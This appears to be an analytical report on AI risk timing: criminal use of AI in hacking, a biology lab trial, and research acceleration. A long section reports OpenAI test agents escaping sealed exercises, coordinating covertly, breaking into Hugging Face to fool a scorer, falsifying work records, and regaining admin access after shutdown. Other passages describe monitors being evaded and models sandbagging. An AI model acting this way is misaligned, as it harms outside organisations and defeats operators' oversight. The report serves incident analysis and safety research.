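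Nearly all the public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models and also sells AI for cyber defence. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, cites a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate and casts doubt on how much difference the AI made. Without a comparison of similar groups with and without AI, nobody can say how many of the break-ins would have happened anyway.

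### How criminals have adopted AI

If attackers needed only an imperfect model and could skip organisational change, ordinary criminals should have adopted AI quickly. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI-related terms and had started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads by hand.

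The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but described its adoption as "patchy and largely ineffective". AI helped skilled programmers check for errors and write routine code, much as it does in legitimate companies. Beginners gained little, and found ready-made attack scripts more useful than code they had to work to get from a chatbot. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence of users succeeding with them.

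Criminals used AI more in schemes that already relied on automation, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising money, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. These schemes fail so often that they are profitable only at a large scale, which fits the claim that attackers can tolerate low reliability. But they often brought in little money and still took a lot of human effort. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

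Hughes and colleagues explain the slow uptake by comparing cybercrime groups to small technology start-ups. Most buy ready-made tools and services rather than invent new attacks. Their difficulties are finding customers, managing staff, moving money and avoiding the police, which a better programming assistant doesn't solve. Criminal businesses also lack outside investors and can't easily share what they learn, so they may find it harder than legitimate firms to experiment with new technology. This is a serious objection to the idea that attackers can skip reorganisation, because criminals who live off regular income also have to run a business.

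Restrictions on the models seem to have helped limit crime. After 2024, forum users complained that ways around safeguards rarely worked for more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even imperfect safeguards add enough cost and inconvenience to hold back crime at scale, though they don't stop determined attackers.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is a smaller study that included more exclusive forums. It analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025, selected from 12,707 search results, and rated about 32% of them as technically advanced. Participants were curious about AI but doubted its quality and worried about exposing themselves to investigators. The conversations mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice.

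Security companies report a similar pattern in 2026. Sophos has seen more offers to hire AI specialists on criminal forums since January, but only a limited number of criminals using generative AI. In June, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals were using AI to speed up routine work and were not embracing autonomous hacking systems, though they had been expected to. Both companies sell protection against cybercrime and so have a reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes their caution worth taking seriously.

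The forum studies may miss successful criminals who keep their methods private, and some of the people posting are undercover investigators or security analysts. Hughes and colleagues covered forums that anyone can join, not closed groups or governments, and their data end before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. They reply that if a new method had worked well, someone would probably have started selling tools or guides for it on the forums, as criminals have done with earlier techniques. This is a fair argument about common crime, but it applies less to a spy agency, or to someone who wants to cause a disaster and doesn't need customers.

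### How soon to expect misuse in hacking

The evidence suggests that skilled and well-funded hacking groups can use a new AI capability soon after they get access to it. In 2025, a state-sponsored group used a publicly available model for hacking even though it often made mistakes, and the best models of 2026 are much more capable. Planners who want to protect a power company or a ministry should assume that such groups will use a new capability within months of getting access, regardless of whether productivity has risen.

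Ordinary criminals have so far adopted AI at a pace closer to that of legitimate businesses. Better models could change this by doing the tasks that now hold criminals back, such as managing money and customers. The change would come partly from the same kinds of product that businesses use, and it could happen quickly once someone packaged those products for sale.

AISI could largely settle how much active defence matters by running the same models on networks with and without defenders. It already plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to its simulations. If models that complete an undefended network in six of ten attempts still succeeded in, say, three of ten against competent defenders, there would be a very strong case for dating the danger from when attackers gain access. If they almost always failed, well-run organisations would not be in danger until better models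 arrived, though small hospitals and local governments would still be exposed.

A second study would have to look outside the laboratory. It could compare successful attacks by low-skilled groups before and after the release of a capable open-weight model, and check whether a market in working AI attack services had appeared. A clear rise in these attacks within a few months, while most firms were still testing the same abilities, would show that ordinary attackers can use them before businesses do. Little change after a year or more of wide access would be strong evidence against this.

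### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biological misuse, a failed experiment can use up weeks of work and scarce materials, so an attacker can't retry it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Their only guidance was safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI.

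The main measure of success was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety classifiers, so those classifiers can't explain the result.

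AI did seem to help with some of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

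The models struggled more with DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences or materials, and these errors were hard for novices to notice. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI found AI less useful as the weeks passed.

Unreliable AI may not be enough for an inexperienced attacker. Someone who can't recognise a wrong answer may spend weeks acting on it, while a trained scientist at a drug company might reject it in minutes. In laboratory work, businesses could therefore benefit before novices do. Trained attackers are more worrying than untrained ones because they can check the model's answers as well as a company scientist can.

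In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it didn't consider the model to have crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a developer's judgement about a possible use, which is much weaker evidence than a trial. But a group with money, equipment and trained staff has fewer of the problems that stopped the students, so the trial offers little reassurance about such a group.

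The trial also does not rule out a large benefit for novices. So few people completed the central tasks that AI could have doubled the success rate without the researchers detecting it. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, whereas a determined group could take longer and divide up the work. The models used in the trial are more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with DNA or spot problems in photographs of experiments more reliably.

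For now, the evidence doesn't show that novices can turn a new AI capability into a biological weapon before businesses can make money from it. Planners should still prepare early, because the harm could be enormous and the uncertainty is mostly about newer models and better-trained people. They shouldn't treat an AI model's high score on a biology test as proof that an untrained person can do the laboratory work.

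A larger trial with current models, again using harmless materials, could settle the question for novices. It would need roughly 300 people per group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A clear doubling would support dating this danger from when novices get access to the model, while a precise estimate of an effect near zero would support a later date. The trial should also include small teams of trained biologists, with and without AI, because a null result for students would leave the danger from experts unresolved.

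## Whether control can be lost inside one company

A criminal has to get hold of a model before misusing it, but a model that acts against its developer's intentions is already running on the developer's computers, so it could do harm before it is released. METR made this argument in January 2025 as a hypothetical. By the autumn of 2026 there were real cases to test it on. In the largest one, most of the AI agents ran on a model that no customer had ever used.

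### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the METR investigation.

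OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. It began launching tens of thousands of them on 7 July, and on 8 July some found a way to exchange messages.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Some coordinated the others' work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of finishing their exercise, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

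On 11 July the agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 of them took part. They ran their own code in 41 separate parts of its production systems, gained administrator-level control over some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first foothold to control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

About 95% of the attacking agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. Only a small number of employees used this model. OpenAI didn't intend to release it, so safety checks tied to a release date would never have applied to it. The other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

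### What the agents were trying to do

METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. This gave METR better evidence about the agents' aims than their actions alone would have.

Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally included programs that can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and that these make up 30% to 40% of the total. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, or 22%. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

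Within hours, the agents found a shortcut to the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents had little reason to steal answers they could already work out. Under that explanation, the attack also seems pointless, because as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer and the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers. An analyst who predicted the agents' behaviour from what would benefit them would not have expected them to attack another company.

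In late July a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's later analysis of about 1,300 transcripts found that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can do something it has identified as wrong in its own reasoning without aiming to cause damage. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

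At least a fifth of the agents METR studied also showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own work, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. The aim was to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. But incident investigators rely on the same records. METR found no large-scale falsification, though it couldn't rule it out.

The investigation had other weaknesses. METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes that took time to catch. METR and OpenAI also agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face broadly agree on how the attack unfolded.

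### Ten weeks of warning signs

Agents had behaved in similar ways since May, and OpenAI had noticed some of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet without permission; an internal team notices at around this time |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test take administrator control of an internal software service |
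| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service; OpenAI finds the intrusion and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
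| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board when they allowed testing to resume.

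The attack began four days after the tests restarted. OpenAI took another nine days to connect it with its own agents, then quickly stopped the tests. If loss of control means that operators can't readily stop a system, OpenAI had not lost control in the full sense. But being able to stop a system doesn't help until the company knows that something is wrong.

Stopping the agents also didn't undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and it began rebuilding the affected machines.

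### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

The agents ran without several protections that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because it would learn little about how well a model can hack if the model couldn't attempt the exercises.

After the attack, OpenAI tested adding the standing instructions and supporting software from its public products, and found that this could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise more than a hundredfold. In early experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it didn't test this.

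The attack is therefore weak evidence about how customers' agents behave, but much better evidence about the period before release. A developer has to test a model without some of its safeguards to learn its full abilities, and needs the results to decide which safeguards to add. The least protected version of a model will therefore often be in use before the public gets any version.

Some of the incidents happened outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet in training tried to break through to the internet because it couldn't reach some linked files. The first note between agents came from an agent that needed a protein database for another training task.

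A hundredfold improvement might also leave some risk when a company runs so many agents. If participation in the message board had fallen by the same factor, about 12 agents would have joined instead of 1,200. One agent was enough to start the board, but 12 could not have carried out projects that occupied hundreds. OpenAI's figure measures attacks on infrastructure rather than participation, so this estimate is rough.

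### Why the harm was limited

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account of the incident. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

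The company still had to replace credentials, rebuild machines and piece together about 17,600 logged events. Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered the analysis because they couldn't distinguish the company's investigators from attackers, so it used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, instead.

The agents could have done more damage, because they had enough access to change Hugging Face's private source code. But they were looking for clues about a scorer, and their activity fell when they found nothing useful. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Nobody at OpenAI had yet realised that an attack was happening, so the small amount of harm is little evidence of how well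 the company could have contained agents with a more destructive aim.

### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

Another unreleased OpenAI model, known for its mathematical ability, was instructed to keep its test results private. But it got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then returned it to internal use. This is a better example of control working, since the company went without a useful research tool while it looked for a solution. But the public appears to have learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

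Delays also affected outside organisations. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. One case, on 18 June, involved a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The government did not hear about it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. The technology writer Glyn Moody reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. He adds that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the case became public.

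Other developers have had such cases too. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed hacking tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is investigating. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three organisations were affected and that the earliest faulty test was in April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed patterns across the industry on 30 September in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

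These cases show that testing a model can endanger outsiders whether or not the public has access to it. Not all of them show an unreleased model causing harm, because some of the models were already available to customers in a safer form.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and hides more important issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but an agent can do something its operators have not authorised without having a will of its own. Hugging Face would have needed the same repairs if the cause had been an ordinary programming error.

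### What a lasting loss of control would require

A break-in that engineers can end in a day isn't a catastrophe. For people to lose control permanently, AI agents would have to keep running after the company tried to stop them. METR examined this possibility in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several months before the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

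METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents given difficult tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

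To study opportunity, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR therefore thought models of the time would find it very hard to do the same, because they relied on written reasoning for difficult tasks.

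METR concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but that the agents couldn't make one highly robust, hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The events of July largely fit this assessment. Hundreds of agents pursued a project that nobody had approved, and OpenAI stopped them once it investigated seriously. But METR's reassurance depends on the company investigating. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

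METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from its study without the public knowing, and that each could remove private information about itself. Partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but they rest on evidence that the companies shared, which limits how reassuring the absence of known attempts to gain power can be.

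The findings also go out of date quickly. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. As of early November, it doesn't appear to have published one. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning and might be the last. The incidents show that harm to outsiders can begin within days of a test, but not how long agents would take to become impossible to stop.

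### How an internal model could shape its successor

A model that helps build the next one could do lasting harm without escaping or hiding copies of itself. Transformer describes how it might alter numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Such sabotage would be hard to catch because researchers don't know the right answer in advance. Even a model without hostile aims might gradually weaken human oversight if it treated that oversight as an obstacle to finishing its work.

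There is some evidence of the first steps. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. Leaving notes falls far short of controlling a successor, and the report doesn't establish that any later model acted on them.

OpenAI's investigation found a more ordinary way for bad behaviour to carry forward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and some agents had earned rewards for completing tasks even though they went outside the limits to do so. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training continued.

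The model had also been training while agents were using the first message board. In July, agents running the model created another board. OpenAI thinks the training had probably made them more likely to think of it. No agent had to plan this, because the reward system had reinforced the behaviour without its designers realising.

Other models could inherit such habits if developers trained them on the research model's output or built them from the model itself. METR didn't investigate whether this had happened. But when OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July, it also stopped work on models derived from it, so some already existed. Even a check before internal use may come too late if training has already taught a model the behaviour.

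### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The more research AI does, the more chances it has to influence its successors. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation.

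Neither figure measures how much faster the research is going. A model can write most of the code while people still make the most important decisions or wait for experiments to finish. As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

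On 5 November METR published a higher estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), over eleven weeks METR staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

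| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. The range is wide enough that Anthropic may not have doubled its pace, though it probably did accelerate.

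METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the speed-up without AI would have been about 1.2 times instead of 1.9, because 20% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but much less sure of the 80% figure.

Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, the company's overall progress could be much slower. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole process would take about half as long:

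0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

The staff figures come from interviews and informal polls, so they may also simply be too high.

The newest models behind these results are not public. Three finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are included. Including them may matter less than that, because Mowshowitz also says the latest ones raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Either way, an observer with access only to released models would have outdated information.

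Outsiders also can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that publishing the details would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, without saying which. He also noted METR's view that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

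In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have passed the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

### When faster research would sustain itself

AI can greatly speed up research without starting a runaway process. Each improvement makes researchers faster, but the next one may be harder to find. Feedback becomes self-sustaining only when the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty.

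Suppose each new generation of AI needs 50% more research than the last, and the first takes six months. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. The table shows how many months each generation would take, depending on how much the previous one speeds up the work. All the numbers are invented.

| Speed-up from each generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
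| None | 6.0 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

In the middle row, AI more than halves the time needed for the fourth generation, yet each generation still takes longer than the one before. In the bottom row, each generation takes less time than the one before, even without more staff or computers. Anthropic could therefore be working twice as fast as before while each generation still takes longer than the last, as in the middle row.

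Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later findings don't contradict this, because METR measured how fast progress had become, not whether it could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. METR did not see significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that judgement. Mowshowitz says a simple extrapolation could put full self-improvement less than a year away. Such a date is very uncertain, because estimates of the current speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9.

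If AI progress began to sustain itself, it would start with a company's internal models and would not show up in economic statistics. The first signs would be in the company's own records, which might show less and less time between equal advances even though staff and computing power stayed the same. Outsiders can currently see those records only when the company invites them to.

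## What economic growth and economic forecasts can say about danger

Whether slow economic growth suggests that dangerous AI is far off depends on whether AI would speed up growth before it could cause a catastrophe. Many people assume it would, and infer from the world economy's current growth of 2% to 3% a year that such AI must be many years away. By 2020, people had given Kokotajlo a more precise version of this argument. They told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should also give close to a 50% chance to world output growing by 8% a year by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. Growth did not reach that rate by 2025.

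### How far slow growth should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous capability is near. She checks the growth figures and sees no acceleration, which she would expect 98% of the time if no such capability were near. She also has to estimate how often growth would still look normal if one *were* near.

If growth usually lags behind danger, it might look normal in 90% of such cases. Her new estimate is then:

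(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 19%

If growth usually comes first, it might look normal in only 20% of such cases:

(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 5%

The table adds a forecaster who gives the two views equal weight and shows what each forecaster should conclude if growth accelerated. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Forecaster's view | Chance that danger is near, if growth looks normal | Chance that danger is near, if growth accelerates |
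|---|---|---|
| Growth usually lags danger | 19% | 56% |
| Undecided | 12% | 85% |
| Growth usually comes first | 5% | 91% |

Two forecasters can react differently to the same slow growth figures without either making a mistake. One who expects growth to come before danger will be greatly reassured, while one who expects growth to lag will barely change their estimate. Arguing from slow growth that danger is distant assumes that growth comes first, which is the point in dispute. The figures can't settle that point either, because a forecaster who began evenly divided between the two views would end up only 54% confident that growth lags.

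Faster growth would be alarming on either view. But if growth usually lags behind capabilities, it will still look normal nine times out of ten when danger is near. A second year of normal growth adds little evidence, because the same delay could explain both years.

### Why growth might come first

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so if he is right, people will see several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes.

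Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains Christiano's reasoning. If a company can build something impressive this year, it could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful version last year. Christiano therefore expects a weaker AI to raise growth to around 50%, probably years before any AI can double world output in a year. He applies the same reasoning to automated research, and expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

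Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could overtake people very suddenly, thinks economic statistics might never show a warning of catastrophe. Regulation can delay AI's effect on growth, as when governments take years to approve self-driving cars, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval. An AI system that wanted to harm people might also pretend to be less capable until it was ready, which would hold growth down in the meantime.

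Yudkowsky also doubts that useful precursors always exist. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, which made little difference, but humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees and built nuclear weapons and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy improvement for long.

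That is a good answer for abilities that companies sell. It works less well for an ability such as deceiving a monitor, because no customer pays for the early versions. Yudkowsky's point about regulation also has limits, because a country that keeps a useful technology off the market gives up little while its rivals grow at 3% but a great deal once they grow at 20%. Regulation would therefore mostly hold back the early, modest gains that forecasters hope to use as a warning.

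Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If the forecaster above saw a one-third chance that growth would lag and a two-thirds chance that it would come first, normal growth would lower her estimate from 20% to about 10%, not 5%.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* responds to this kind of argument by distinguishing two meanings of "takeoff". Capability takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff, which Christiano's doublings measure, is how quickly AI systems go from having a significant effect on the world, such as adding $5 trillion a year to output, to having a transformative one.

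Impact takeoff will be slower than capability takeoff if capabilities improve quickly but regulation and safety concerns ease only over decades. It will be faster if firms adopt advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones. In Davidson's extreme example, regulation prevents almost all economic effects until a misaligned system suddenly takes power. He calls economic measures lagging indicators and warns that they may not change until long after dangerous capabilities exist.

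Davidson measures capability by the share of the world's mental work that AI could readily do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. AI that could do 20% of this work could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. He thinks that by the time AI can do all of it, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it had that goal.

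In his simulations, which Open Philanthropy published, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years. One run in ten takes 0.8 years or less, and one in ten takes 12.5 years or more. The simulations leave out delays in adoption, so the next table adds two assumed delays and compares the date when AI can do all mental work with the date when the 20% milestone shows up in output.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Adoption takes 1 year | Adoption takes 5 years |
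|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | Full capability first, by 0.2 years | Full capability first, by 4.2 years |
| 2.9 years | Output first, by 1.9 years | Full capability first, by 2.1 years |
| 12.5 years | Output first, by 11.5 years | Output first, by 7.5 years |

Therefore, even if Christiano is right that weaker systems come first, the warning could arrive too late if firms are slow to use them. A system might also become dangerous well before it can do all mental work, which would shorten every warning in the table.

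Davidson still finds economic output useful because it is correlated with military power and technological progress and allows comparisons with the past. For each doubling of world output, he divides the time the previous doubling took by the time this one took. Successive doublings of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years would give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was a ratio of about 2. The doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and every doubling since has had a lower one.

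### Why total output reacts late

Economic output can respond slowly to AI even if firms adopt it immediately. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it hardly changes total output.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, AI starts at 0.5% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year.

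| Year | AI's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 21% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 34% | 23.6% |

AI progress is perfectly steady here. For the first three years, an economist could mistake the resulting growth for an ordinary boom, but four years later growth is so fast that Davidson expects people would struggle to keep up.

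Bottlenecks can also hide progress. Suppose AI makes half of what a household buys ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged. The money that used to buy one basket of goods now buys about 1.8. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys only about 2 baskets. The technology is a thousand times better at its part of the work in the second case than in the first, but the household is only about 10% better off.

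Davidson's growth model has a similar limit. If the number of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, even infinite mental labour raises output only about fourfold. A hundred billion AI workers can design houses very quickly, but building them still takes physical work. The limit applies much less to a system that only has to break into computers or persuade officials.

### Capability, growth and revenue in 2026

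AI capability has clearly grown faster than the economy. UK AISI calculates that the 80% time horizon of leading models has doubled about every four months since late 2024, yet Thompson found that US growth in 2026 was only average. People who think growth will speed up only after AI becomes dangerous would expect this pattern, but Christiano would also expect it in the years before a four-year doubling of economic output, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

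AI companies' revenue should react sooner than total output. In the example above, AI revenue doubles in the first year, while overall growth rises by only half a percentage point. A firm also pays for an AI system when it starts using it, which may be years before it has reorganised enough to produce more. A company's market value can react earlier still, because investors pay for income they expect later. In 2020 Kokotajlo agreed with a critic that the market value of leading AI projects was a significantly better guide than world output.

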